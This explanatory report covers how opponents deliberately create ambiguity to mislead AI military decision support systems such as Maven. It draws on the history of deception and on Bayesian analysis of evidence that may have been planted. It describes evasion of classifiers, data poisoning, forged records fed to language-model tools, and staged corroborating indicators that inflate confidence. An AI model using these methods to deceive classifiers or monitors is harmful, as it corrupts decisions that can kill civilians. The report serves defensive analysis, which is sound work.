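# AI decision support when other parties deliberately make the situation ambiguous

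## What is deliberate ambiguity, and who creates it?

Deliberate ambiguity is uncertainty that someone creates so that another party misjudges what something is or cannot decide what to do about it. Armies use it against each other, smugglers use it against customs officers, and thieves use it against banks. It matters for software because armed forces, coastguards and banks now use software to sort what they observe, and the people they observe know this.

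In an invented case, an army is fighting an armed group that holds a town. The army uses software to help identify the town's buildings. One building near the market is either a weapons store or a clinic. Drone video shows vans backing up to its side door at night. The town's health register lists the address as a clinic. On an intercepted call, a man talks about moving "the boxes" there. The software combines this evidence and gives a probability of 0.7 that the building is a weapons store and 0.3 that it is a clinic. An officer has to decide whether to attack. The law of war allows an attack on a weapons store (a legitimate target) and forbids one on a working clinic (a protected target).

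Several parties might gain from a mistake. The armed group gains if the army mistakes a building where it keeps rockets for a clinic. The group may also gain if the army bombs a real clinic, since pictures of the damage reduce support for the army. A neighbour with a grudge against the clinic's owner could phone in a false tip about rockets. The ambiguity could also be unintended, if the clinic moved out last spring and no clerk updated the register. The officer could see the same 0.7 in each of these cases.

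### From data to decision

A classifier is software that assigns a label to an input, such as an image or a set of records, usually with a score for each possible label. A recommender ranks a set of options. A decision support system is the broader category of software that sorts, classifies or recommends while a person formally decides. It may contain a dozen classifiers and a recommender, or no AI at all. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows a written rule and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems extract their rules from large amounts of data, and those rules can be hard for anyone to read. An opponent can beat a written rule by finding out what it is, but has to probe a learned rule for weak spots that its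 owners may not know about either.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort the work of decision support systems into describing, predicting and recommending, and note that a system may do one or all of these. They contrast decision support with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person stepping in. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill directly, whereas one by a decision support system does harm only if a person acts on it. A single machine can fall into either category, though. The Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires.

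The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform of this kind, which the company Palantir builds. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, the path runs roughly like this:

1. Sensors and records supply data. In 2024 the Maven deployment at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.
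2. Classifiers turn data into labels. Computer-vision models pick out possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and a yellow box appears around each one on the user's screen.
3. Analysts check the labels, on one map that also carries what the military holds on its own forces and on civilians in the area.
4. For a chosen target, a recommender ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, using things like distance, fuel and time to strike.
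5. A person picks an option, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds.

Other systems also rank the targets. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an illustrative case in which analysts receive a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the damage to nearby civilian infrastructure for each entry. A person still authorises the attack, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that the software has already framed the choice.

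That worry grows when someone is tampering with the inputs. A false detail that enters at the first step as a van or a line in a register is, by the last step, part of a number next to a rank. Fewer people also work on the steps in between. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that with Maven a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Presumably some of the people no longer needed would have looked at the raw pictures.

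### Three ways to interfere

Co-location means that protected and legitimate targets share one place. The ambiguity exists in the town itself, before anyone collects information about it. If the group stores rockets in the basement while doctors treat patients upstairs, the video and the register are both accurate, and so are the labels "weapons store" and "clinic". A classifier that must choose one label has no single right answer, and sharper cameras will only show both uses more clearly. Co-location can also be accidental, since a garrison in a crowded town may have nowhere else to go.

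Disguises and decoys create ambiguity in what sensors receive, and they can work without fooling a human eye. A disguise makes the real thing look like something else, while a decoy imitates the real thing. Posey and Zesinger (2025), in *Thinking Through Deception on the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, describe emitters that could make an array of sensors report an unarmed cargo plane when a drone carrying bombs is flying past. In Operation Bolo, in 1967, American F-4 fighters copied the radio chatter of the less agile F-105 and carried its jamming pods. North Vietnamese pilots came up to attack what they thought were F-105s and lost seven aircraft, while the Americans lost none. The sensors had correctly reported the signals they received. When a disguise targets a trained model, machine-learning researchers call it evasion, which means changing the model's input so that it misclassifies, without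 changing the model itself.

Someone can falsify the records a system reads when it makes its judgment, for example by editing the health register, phoning in a false tip or forging a delivery note. There are now more opportunities to do this because Maven includes language-model tools that work on documents its users upload, so a forged document can be an input just as a picture can. An attacker can also act earlier, by corrupting the examples that engineers train a model on so that it later makes the errors the attacker wants. This is called data poisoning. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list data poisoning among the ways to compromise a military system, though the evidence they cite for such failures comes from experiments with AI models and not from the battlefield.

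A record can mislead even when no enemy has tampered with it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a preliminary military assessment that US maps were apparently misleading before an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A decision support system may be unable to distinguish an honest mistake from a forgery.

### Confusion and false certainty

The standard vocabulary for a deceiver's goals comes from *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School. It defines deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. In its account, the deceiver aims first to shape what the victim believes, then to influence what the victim does as a result, and finally to benefit from those actions. A lie that the victim believes but never acts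 on therefore achieves only the first goal.

By this definition, co-location is not necessarily deception. An armed group that openly parks a rocket launcher beside a hospital makes the army's decision harder without misrepresenting anything, so lie detection will not help the army.

Ambiguity-increasing deception aims to leave the opponent unsure. The British used it before the 1943 invasion of Sicily, when they threatened other plausible places around the Mediterranean and staged two postponements of the fake landings, so that the Germans were confused about where and when the invasion would come. An unsure opponent tends to wait for more information or spread its forces thinly to cover every possibility. The false threats have to be believable and serious enough that ignoring them would be reckless.

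Misleading deception, by contrast, is meant to make an opponent confident in one wrong conclusion. Germany did this to Stalin in 1941 by passing off the troops on the Soviet border as an exercise linked to the planned invasion of Britain. A 2019 US Army manual, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes the victim as "especially certain and very wrong". According to the manual, ambiguity works on indecisive commanders who avoid risk, while false certainty often works on strong-minded commanders who accept it.

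Software often has a threshold, which a deceiver can exploit almost as well as a person's temperament. Suppose the building by the market does hold rockets. Without interference, the software would score it 0.9 for being a weapons store, and it recommends attacking anything above 0.8. The group parks an ambulance at the door and gets the address onto the health register. The score falls to 0.7, the building drops off the list, and an analyst asks for another week of drone flights, which gives the group a week to move the rockets. The group needed to lower the score by only about 0.1, and it would need to lower it by less if the army set a higher threshold.

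A misleading deception would push the score much further, to perhaps 0.03 for weapons store and 0.97 for clinic. A real clinic would get the same scores, so they give no sign of deception. A rule that sends every middling score to a human reviewer will therefore miss this kind of deception. It will catch some ambiguous scenes, but it may miss others, because a classifier can return a high score for a scene that would baffle a careful person.

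The two kinds of deception also mix. A model may label each of forty inflatable rocket launchers as real with 0.95 confidence. Its labels are then all wrong, but an officer who knows the group owns about six launchers is confused rather than misled. Daniel and colleagues suggest treating the outcomes of deception as a continuum from complete confusion to complete misdirection. They observe that misleading deceptions often become ambiguous when the victim hesitates, and that pure misdirection is rare because prudent commanders prepare for more than one possibility. Commanders can only do this if they hear about the other possibilities, which a system that passes on only its top label leaves out.

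### Why an opponent is not noise

Engineers already know a good deal about data made uncertain by noise, such as blurred camera images, scattered radar returns and mistyped addresses. Nobody creates this noise to mislead the system. Independent errors tend to cancel out, so twenty blurred photographs taken on different days are usually better than one. But twenty photographs of the same decoy are little better than one, because they all share the same error.

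Suppose a classifier labels 98% of test pictures correctly, and most of its failures are trucks under one pattern of tarpaulin. That tarpaulin appears only occasionally in ordinary traffic, so the army accepts the 2% error rate. Then the armed group notices that trucks with that tarpaulin keep surviving and buys it for all its trucks. The classifier's test score is still 98%, but it now misses nearly all of the group's trucks. Let err(x) be the chance of a mistake on case x. Against noise, the relevant error rate is the average of err(x) over the cases that happen to turn up, while against an opponent it is closer to the largest err(x) among the cases the opponent is able to stage.

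Opponents who create ambiguity also have limits. A group that covers its trucks with tarpaulins to confuse an army's classifier can see which trucks the army hit and which it spared, but it has to guess why. The tarpaulin may have worked, or there may have been cloud that day. Daniel and colleagues identify feedback as a key element in successful deception, which suggests that an army can protect its classifier partly by making its own reactions hard to read.

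In one of the essays in their volume, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin goes further, arguing that each strategic deception is a unique event and so can't be predicted from the statistics of many similar events. If that held generally, it would be a serious problem for trained classifiers, which make exactly this kind of prediction. It probably holds for something like the plan to mislead Stalin. It is much less convincing for inflatable launchers and painted roofs, which armies produce in quantity and engineers can collect examples of. But those examples go out of date whenever the other side chooses to change its methods.

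Civilian systems face the same problem. Banks screen card payments for fraud, and a thief with a stolen card can make a few small purchases to see which ones the bank lets through. Fraud screening is the harsher test in one respect, because the thief gets an answer within seconds and can try again at once, while an armed group may wait weeks for one ambiguous result. Port authorities and coastguards follow ships by the identity and position that each ship broadcasts, and a crew that wants to hide a visit to a port can switch the transmitter off or broadcast a false position. These broadcasts also feed military systems directly, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the inputs to MetaConstellation, another Palantir product that merges sensor data.

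### Systems in use in 2026

Maven is the largest system for which there are public figures. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that a Pentagon official put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official said that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. That is about 340 a day, which leaves little time to check whether someone arranged the evidence. Allies are buying Maven too, including Poland, which has signed a contract, according to Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

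Most public information about Israel's systems comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to Wood and colleagues' summary of these reports, a system called Lavender scores individuals on factors such as call patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. Another system, Gospel, assesses buildings and other structures. Israel says that a human must approve every strike, and has played down Gospel as little more than a spreadsheet. A person who changes address often may be a militant in hiding or may have lost a home to the bombing, so a score like Lavender's can be wrong even when nobody is trying to deceive the system.

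According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Ukraine uses a system called Delta, and China is experimenting with tactical and strategic decision support. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that belligerents in the Russia–Ukraine war have used such systems. Much less is public about Russian systems than about Maven, however, and outsiders can say little about how easily an opponent could mislead them.

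## What does the history of deception show about when it works?

Little is public about how often opponents have fooled systems like Maven. The record of people deceiving each other in war is much longer, and some of it is quantitative.

### Whaley's battles

Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, studied 168 battles from 17 wars between 1914 and 1968 to determine whether and how each attacker had achieved surprise. The CIA's in-house journal summarised his results in an introduction to *Deception*, by Davis and Grabo, two American analysts whose job was to warn of enemy attacks.

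Attackers who achieved surprise clearly won more often. In 50 battles with intense surprise, the attacker lost only once and far exceeded its goals 17 times. In 50 battles without surprise, the attacker lost 30 times and did much better than expected once. Attackers with surprise lost an average of one man for every 15 the other side lost, compared with one for every 1.7 without it.

Secrecy alone rarely achieved surprise. Whaley could attribute to it only four of 61 strategic surprises, which concern a whole campaign, and at most seven of 54 tactical surprises, which happen on the battlefield. Deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82% of the strategic surprises and 57% of the tactical ones. He concluded that planning a deception makes surprise eight times as likely.

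The 82% is the share of surprises that involved deception, but a planner wants to know the share of deceptions that lead to surprise. If armies had tried strategic deception 200 times and achieved surprise in 50 of them, those 50 would still make up 82% of the 61 surprises, even though deception had failed three times out of four. The "eight times" figure does compare battles with and without deception planning, but it depends on historians having noticed the failures, and a feint that nobody on the other side saw leaves little trace in the archives. An army with the time and staff for an elaborate deception probably also had time to prepare the attack well, so better preparation presumably explains part of those casualty ratios.

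### Ten maxims

Around 1980 a CIA-sponsored study, *Deception Maxims*, turned cases like Whaley's into ten rules for planners. It warned that its cases were a convenience sample, meaning that the researchers chose battles they had good records of rather than drawing them at random. Its counts therefore can't give the odds that the next deception will work. The maxims are more like informed advice, and some have support from outside the sample.

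The most important maxim is that it is easier to reinforce what an opponent already believes than to change it. Someone who expects an attack in the north will read a doubtful radio message as a sign of one, so the deceiver has to plant very little. To make them expect an attack in the south instead, the deceiver needs evidence that they can't explain away, and every extra planted item is another chance to get caught. *Tactical military deception* (Van Vleet, 1985), a US Army officer's thesis that reworked Whaley's cases, repeats a finding from experimental psychology that people ignore or twist information that conflicts with their strong predispositions.

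Van Vleet recounts a comparison of two reports by veterans of Second World War deception, one a planner at the Allied headquarters in Europe and the other the German general Hans von Greiffenberg. Both advised strict secrecy, control from one central headquarters, and a lie mixed with true information and confirmed by more than one source. Oddly, neither advised playing to the enemy's expectations. Van Vleet thinks deception planners may have done this without identifying it as a method.

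Another maxim is that deception gets harder as the victim gains channels, the separate routes by which information arrives, but more convincing with each channel the deceiver controls. The study also recommended that planners seek feedback on what the victim believes, and consider saving a good means of deception until the stakes are high enough.

The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 shows that a deceiver can exploit its record of accurate statements, and that the victim may not find out until afterwards. The Soviet Union announced a series of military exercises as cover for its troop movements, and many American analysts accepted the announcements because similar ones had been accurate for years. According to Davis and Grabo, some reviews written after the invasion still described the exercises as if they had taken place. They argue that Soviet denials about missiles in Cuba in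 1962 likewise carried some weight only because the Soviet Union rarely lied directly to the American president.

The study also favored misleading deception over the ambiguity-increasing kind where planners had the choice. Van Vleet illustrates the difference with a duel in which Blue and Red can each kill the other with one shot. If Blue puts up a dummy that looks more real than Blue does, Red shoots the dummy and Blue shoots Red. If the dummy looks exactly like Blue, Red has a 50% chance of picking the right target, while Blue has only one target. Red could move closer to tell them apart, but then Blue gets the first shot. So even if a misleading deception goes slightly wrong, Blue is still better off than with no dummy.

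### Operation Bodyguard

Operation Bodyguard, the Allied deception plan for the 1944 invasion of France, began with many false threats and later narrowed to one. In the months before the landings, the Allies appeared to threaten Norway, the Balkans and several stretches of the French coast. They sent radio messages from an imaginary army in Scotland about preparations for Norway. Germany could not safely dismiss any of these threats, so it kept divisions in places where no invasion was coming.

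Once troops landed in Normandy, the Germans would know where at least one attack was, so the planners needed the German command to believe that Normandy was a diversion and that the main landing would follow at the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France closest to England. They invented much of an army group in south-east England and put a real and famous general, George Patton, in charge of it. Three days after the landings, the double agent Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo, told his German handlers that Normandy was a feint. Germany kept strong forces around Calais for weeks while the Allies built up their own in Normandy.

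Conditions were nearly ideal for the deception. German commanders had long thought the Allies would most likely land at the Pas-de-Calais, because it offered the shortest crossing and the shortest route to Germany. The British controlled practically all of Germany's spies in Britain, and Allied fighters kept most German reconnaissance aircraft away, so few sources could contradict the story. British codebreakers also read German messages, which let the planners see which parts of the story Berlin believed.

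The deception worked because the Germans already expected a landing near Calais, but that also makes it hard for historians to say how much the deception added. Some of those divisions might have stayed there without any help from Garbo. A deception that reinforces a belief is easier to carry out than one that changes it, but harder to evaluate, because the victim might have made the same mistake anyway.

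### Dazzle ships

Ship camouflage in the First World War raised the same problem in a testable form. British and American painters covered ships in bold, clashing shapes, a style known as dazzle. No paint hides a ship in all weathers, so Norman Wilkinson, the artist who ran the British scheme, aimed to make submarine captains misjudge a ship's course. A captain had to aim a torpedo at where the ship would be, so an error about its heading could cause a miss. Meese and Strong (2025), in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, put the total at about 4,000 merchant ships and more than 400 warships, at a cost of £2.5 million in 1918 money.

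After the war the British found no clear evidence that dazzle had ever confused the enemy. The Americans pointed out that only 1% of their painted ships had sunk, but they did not compare these with unpainted ones.

Leo Blodgett, an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the first known measurements for his 1919 thesis. He placed painted model ships on a belt that stood in for the sea. Observers looked at them through a periscope and set a dial to the heading they saw. His designs used false perspective to make the bow seem to point further away from the viewer. Some heading errors exceeded 60°, while plain grey and black models produced almost none.

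When Meese and Strong rechecked Blodgett's tables, they excluded 40 of the 288 readings, mostly because his arithmetic did not add up or because the observer had made a different kind of mistake, such as taking the stern for the bow. More seriously, Blodgett had averaged the size of the errors and ignored their direction. On average, ships heading partly towards the viewer seemed to be turned away from their true heading by 31.4°, while ships heading partly away seemed to be turned towards the viewer by 18.0°. Both groups therefore looked closer to side-on than they were. False perspective can't explain this, since it should always make the bow seem turned further away from the viewer.

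Meese and Strong explain the pattern with two effects. Let h be a pull towards side-on, parallel to the horizon, and let w be the twist that comes from the paint. The two add up for approaching ships and work against each other for departing ones:

h + w = 31.4°
h − w = 18.0°

This gives h = 24.7° and w = 6.7°, so the paint accounts for roughly a fifth of the effect that Blodgett's approaching ships seemed to show. The paper calls the larger effect hysteresis, while the university's press release on AlphaGalileo, a science news service, calls it the horizon effect. It arises because a distant ship angled slightly towards the viewer has nearly the same outline as one angled slightly away. A viewer with little other information minimises the expected error by guessing that the ship is side-on.

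Blodgett's near-zero errors for grey ships remained unexplained, because those ships should have shown the horizon effect too. Meese and Strong took six of his photographs, edited the dazzle paint to plain grey, and showed both versions to 16 volunteers. The pull towards the horizon was 19.4° for both the dazzle and the grey ships, and the paint moved the perceived heading by about 3°. Blodgett's grey-ship results are therefore probably wrong, and it is unclear from his thesis who took those readings or how many there were. The 3° figure is rough because the photographs were few and black-and-white, but Blodgett needed this comparison between painted and grey versions of the same ship. In an earlier online experiment, Lovell and colleagues (2024, *Dazzle camouflage*) also found the horizon effect on every ship, including grey ones, and it typically cancelled out the benefit of the twist.

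These experiments tested misleading deception by measuring how far the paint shifted the average judgment. Dazzle may still have helped by making captains' judgments more scattered, so that more of them missed, but nobody has tested this properly. Blodgett's readings were very scattered, but he also varied the weather and lighting without tracking their effects.

Anyone who tests disguises against a classifier can repeat Blodgett's mistake. If a model misses 40% of trucks under a new camouflage net and 35% of bare trucks photographed at the same distance in the same haze, the net has raised the miss rate by only 5 percentage points. Testing only the covered trucks would make the net look much more effective.

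### Counting tanks in Kosovo

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its Serb-led forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo. As NATO pilots hunted for tanks and guns, the Yugoslav army hid its vehicles and put out dummies. NATO, the side being deceived, also measured the results. In The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, a military official in Belgrade says that crews fired their missiles and then replaced the batteries with mock-ups, which NATO aircraft came back to bomb. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019), the US National Defense University's publisher, remembers more and more decoys as the war went on. He also describes Serbian forces driving from village to village in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules forbade him to attack.

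These are the main counts of what NATO hit:

| | US claim at the end of the war | NATO's revised count of vehicles and guns struck, September 1999 | Found destroyed on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93, including self-propelled guns | 26: 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 12 (NATO) or 18 (*Newsweek*) |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 389 | 20 (*Newsweek*) |

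CBS News' *NATO: Less Damage To Serbs* reported the revised totals. A British government answer in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, breaks down the 26 wrecks. Critics often compare the 14 tanks among them with NATO's figure of 93, but that figure includes self-propelled guns, so it should be compared with all 26 wrecks.

The dispute intensified in May 2000, when *Newsweek* published what it called a suppressed US Air Force report. According to The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*, investigators on the ground had found evidence for only 58 of 744 "confirmed" strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* replied that nothing had been suppressed and that *Newsweek* had obtained a working draft from a team assigned to study the effects of munitions. NATO's assessors had accepted a strike if at least two sources supported it, such as cockpit video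 and the pilot's report. They said that the Yugoslavs had quickly removed damaged vehicles, and pilots had often reported that a vehicle hit one day was gone the next.

A critic replied in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that only 40 of the 956 munitions aimed at tanks were precision-guided, and that the team on the ground believed pilots had mistaken other vehicles, some of them civilian, for armour. The team also found no drag marks where a heavy vehicle should have left them. Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks under an arms control agreement at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later, but it had reasons to misreport that figure, and the total could also have changed for reasons other than bombing.

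The two counts also measure different things, since "struck" includes vehicles that were damaged and later repaired, while 26 includes only those left behind. The number of tanks destroyed outright is probably much closer to 26. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, argued that the bombing had succeeded anyway because it forced the tanks into hiding. That is a fair point, because an army can't use its tanks while they are hidden. But the killing and expulsions continued, some of them carried out by troops in those civilian vehicles.

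The gap of 67 includes decoys, bombs that missed, wrecks of things other than tanks, vehicles hit twice and tanks that the army towed away. Nobody has managed to separate these, so the gap can't be used as a count of successful decoys. Kosovo still shows how badly an air force can misjudge its own results, even with cockpit video. If engineers had trained a classifier on those confirmed strikes, every decoy on the list would have served as an example of a real tank.

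### What carries over to machines

The role of prior beliefs carries over most directly to AI, because a trained model also has them, learned from its training examples. When an image is too blurred to identify, the model tends to fall back on whatever was common in those examples, much as Blodgett's observers defaulted to seeing ships side-on. An opponent can exploit this by making a target look like the ordinary case. If most of the clinics in the training data had an ambulance outside, parking an ambulance outside a weapons store will disguise it better than an elaborate story would. Engineers are better placed than the people the Allies deceived in 1944, because they can measure a model's biases before an opponent does.

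The maxim about channels also applies, as long as only independent sources are counted as separate channels. Maven's many data sources should make deception harder, but Germany also had many agents in Britain, and one British organisation ran them all. If a register entry and a delivery note come from the same clerk, the army has one channel, and software that treats them as two independent confirmations will be too confident.

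Deceivers can probably find out more easily whether a deception is working when the target is a machine. The Allies needed codebreakers to learn what German leaders believed, but an armed group that has a copy of the model, or of a similar one, can test disguises in private before any drone flies over.

Other lessons do not transfer. Whaley's percentages describe surprise attacks by armies, in battles that historians had written about, so they would be a poor starting estimate of whether a particular van near a market is a decoy. The old rule that a lie must be plausible also depends on a human audience. The striped trucks seen in Ukraine look very strange to a person, but that may not matter if they are meant to deceive a drone's software.

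People also become suspicious when they discover a decoy. An analyst who finds out that one rocket launcher in a field is inflatable will look again at the others. A classifier that scores each image separately will give the next launcher the same score as before, say 0.95, unless someone has built a way to pass the discovery on to it.

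## How much is a piece of evidence worth when someone may have planted it?

An analyst who has just found an inflatable launcher trusts the next launcher less. Engineers can give software the same caution with Bayes' rule, a formula for working out how far a new piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

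The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick's account of tests inside the CIA, gives the example of troops moving to a border. If such a move is twice as likely when war is coming as when it isn't, a report of it doubles the odds of war. The analysts in the tests judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a computer updated the odds.

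Suppose an army is searching a town where 20% of the buildings are weapons stores, and its drones look for vans unloading at night. Vans turn up at 80% of the stores and at 10% of the other buildings, since bakeries also get deliveries at night. The likelihood ratio is 80/10 = 8, so seeing vans at a building raises the odds that it is a store from 1:4 to 8:4, a probability of 67%. If the town has 100 buildings, vans visit 16 of the 20 stores and 8 of the 80 others, and 16 out of 24 is also 67%.

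### When the opponent stages the evidence

Now suppose the armed group that owns the stores starts sending empty vans to 30% of the other buildings, perhaps to waste the army's drone flights or to get the army to bomb a clinic. The group sends vans to 24 of the 80 other buildings, and vans appear at 10% of the remaining 56 for ordinary reasons, so about 30 of the 80, or 37%, have vans outside. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 80%/37%, or about 2.2, and a building with vans outside has only a 35% chance of being a store.

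If the group also keeps vans away from half of its real stores, they appear at 40% of stores and 37% of other buildings. Seeing vans at a building then raises the probability that it is a store from 20% to 21%, even though the drone's camera works perfectly in every case. If the group kept vans away from more than about 54% of its stores, seeing them would be evidence that a building is not a store.

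The absence of vans also loses its value. Before the group began staging and hiding vans, a building without any had a 5% chance of being a store, which was a fairly good reason to leave it alone. Afterward the chance is 19%, so the army can no longer use vans to clear innocent buildings or to find stores.

These sums split "not a store" into two possibilities, an ordinary building and one dressed up as a store. Zlotnick describes how such a split can mislead. As a large country threatens a small one, analysts who doubt it will invade start to expect heavy pressure short of invasion. Troops would move to the border in that case too, so a report of troop movements hardly changes the odds, even though in hindsight it looks like an obvious warning. An analyst who can always answer "they staged it" likewise learns nothing from evidence. Staging therefore needs its own probability, which evidence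 can lower as well as raise.

People find it difficult to weigh evidence that may have been planted. Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, asked 180 people to judge whether a suspect was a mob hitman, starting from a probability of 10%. Two police inspectors gave their opinions. There was a 10% chance that both worked for the mob, in which case they knew the truth and always lied. Otherwise, each was right 95% of the time.

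Suppose both inspectors say the suspect is the hitman. If they were certainly honest, the probability that he is would be 98%. With the 10% chance of corruption, it is only 47%, and the probability that they are corrupt rises to 52%. If both say he is not the hitman, the probability that they are corrupt should fall to about 1%, because honest inspectors would nearly always say that about such a suspect. Only about one participant in ten realized that it should fall. If the inspectors contradict each other, they can't both be corrupt, since both would have told the same lie. Participants still put the chance of corruption at 25% on average. They did better once independent witnesses had also reported.

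### Agreement that one person can arrange

Suppose the army has three indicators for the same building. A drone sees the vans, an intercepted call mentions the address, and an informant says rockets are inside. Each indicator appears at 80% of weapons stores and 10% of other buildings. If the indicators are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, and the probability that the building is a weapons store is 99%.

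But one officer in the armed group could arrange all three indicators by sending vans to an empty school, having someone mention it on a phone the army listens to, and feeding the story to the informant. If the officer does this at 30% of the buildings that aren't stores, about 24 of them show all three indicators. About ten of the real stores do (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%). A building with all three therefore has about a 30% chance of being a store.

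Seeing all three indicators now gives a lower probability of a store than seeing the vans alone, which gave 35%, because real stores often lack one indicator while staged buildings always have all three. A building with exactly two would have an 84% probability of being a store, at least until the group noticed and began leaving one out of its staged buildings.

| What the army sees | What the armed group does at other buildings | Probability of a weapons store |
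|---|---|---|
| Vans | Nothing | 67% |
| Vans | Stages them at 30% | 35% |
| Vans | Stages them at 30%, and hides them at half the real stores | 21% |
| All three indicators | Nothing | 99% |
| All three indicators | Stages each one separately, at a different random 30% | 72% |
| All three indicators | Stages all three together at 30% | 30% |
| All three indicators | Stages two together at 30%, but can't reach the informant | 81% |

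Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if the sources are hard to corrupt together. The last row differs from the one above it only in that the group doesn't know who the informant is. An army should therefore ask how many separate efforts an opponent would need to produce its evidence, because counting sources can be very misleading.

Language models, which now read documents for systems like Maven, can make the same mistake. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, along with either one news report or three identical copies of it from different outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims with one report and 71% with three copies. It accepted none when all three copies came from the same outlet, so the number of outlet names seems to have mattered more than the evidence. Gemini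 2.5 Pro accepted 76% with three copies, but none once a note explained that they were reprints of one story. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. Copies can also be hard to spot if they have been reworded. When language models reworded 200 real articles, text-matching software failed to link any of the new versions to the originals.

In practice, sources are often partly dependent, as when two informants have different contacts but drink in the same café. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. The three reports are worth three independent ones if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 and 1.3 at two levels of partial dependence, and one if they are exact copies.

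A common fix is to tell a model to count each source once, which is correct when reports are copies but discounts other reports too heavily. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction, and their answers moved further from the correct probability when the reports' errors were unrelated. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in that case, but it did better when the reports were copies.

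A system therefore needs to know how its reports are related, and the reports may not reveal it. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method that reads only the reports can reliably distinguish copying from real corroboration, because the same text can arise either way. Bara also had a language model write up to 32 reports from a single body of evidence, then combined them as if they were independent. The resulting range for the answer contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32. Adding separate bodies of evidence fixed the problem. A system can deliberately add separate evidence only if it has provenance (the recorded origin, date and handling of each item), which an opponent may also try to forge.

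Having several AI agents check each other is a doubtful substitute for independent evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents built on the same model, or reading the same documents, may supply much less independent information than three separate messages suggest. It also reports that models more readily adopt an outside source's error when it matches an answer they already found plausible. The deception planners' maxim about reinforcing existing beliefs seems to apply to models too.

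### The staging rate depends on the system

The armed group chooses how often to stage evidence, and it has no reason to send empty vans around town unless the army reacts to vans. If an engineer measures how often vans appear at stores and other buildings before the system is in use, those rates will probably change afterwards.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury first publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may then change the features it uses. These changes reduce Contestant's payoff, so Contestant makes them only if the gain from a better label is larger. Jury wants labels that are correct for Contestant's original features, so it has to anticipate the changes when choosing a classifier.

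Their opening example is a school that admits children by the number of books at home, which is a good predictor of success at school. Suppose the children who will do well come from homes with at least 50 books, a place is worth £200 to a family, and a book costs £10. A family will then buy up to 19 books to get in. If the school publishes a cutoff of 50, every family with 31 or more books gets in. If it publishes a cutoff of 69, only families with 50 or more get in, and those are the families whose children will do well.

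The higher cutoff forces people who are already qualified to make an extra effort because others might cheat, as *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) also shows in a simple numerical case. In the school example, a family with 55 books has to buy 14 that it doesn't want.

Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for finding a nearly optimal cutoff when the cost of faking is a value for the end point minus a value for the starting point, or zero if the difference is negative. Buying books fits this condition, because a family pays the price of its new total minus the price of the books it already had. The researchers prove that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary costs, which means that nobody knows a fast general solution. Their method did better than a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when spammers faked only a little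 and the estimate of the spammers' costs was rough.

Shifting the cutoff is harder to justify in a war. Suppose real stores get at least ten night deliveries a week and could manage with six. An army that expected them to cut back would flag every building with six or more deliveries. That would catch the stores, but also a bakery that gets seven. Unlike the families, who know the school's rule and can respond to it, the baker doesn't know there is a rule.

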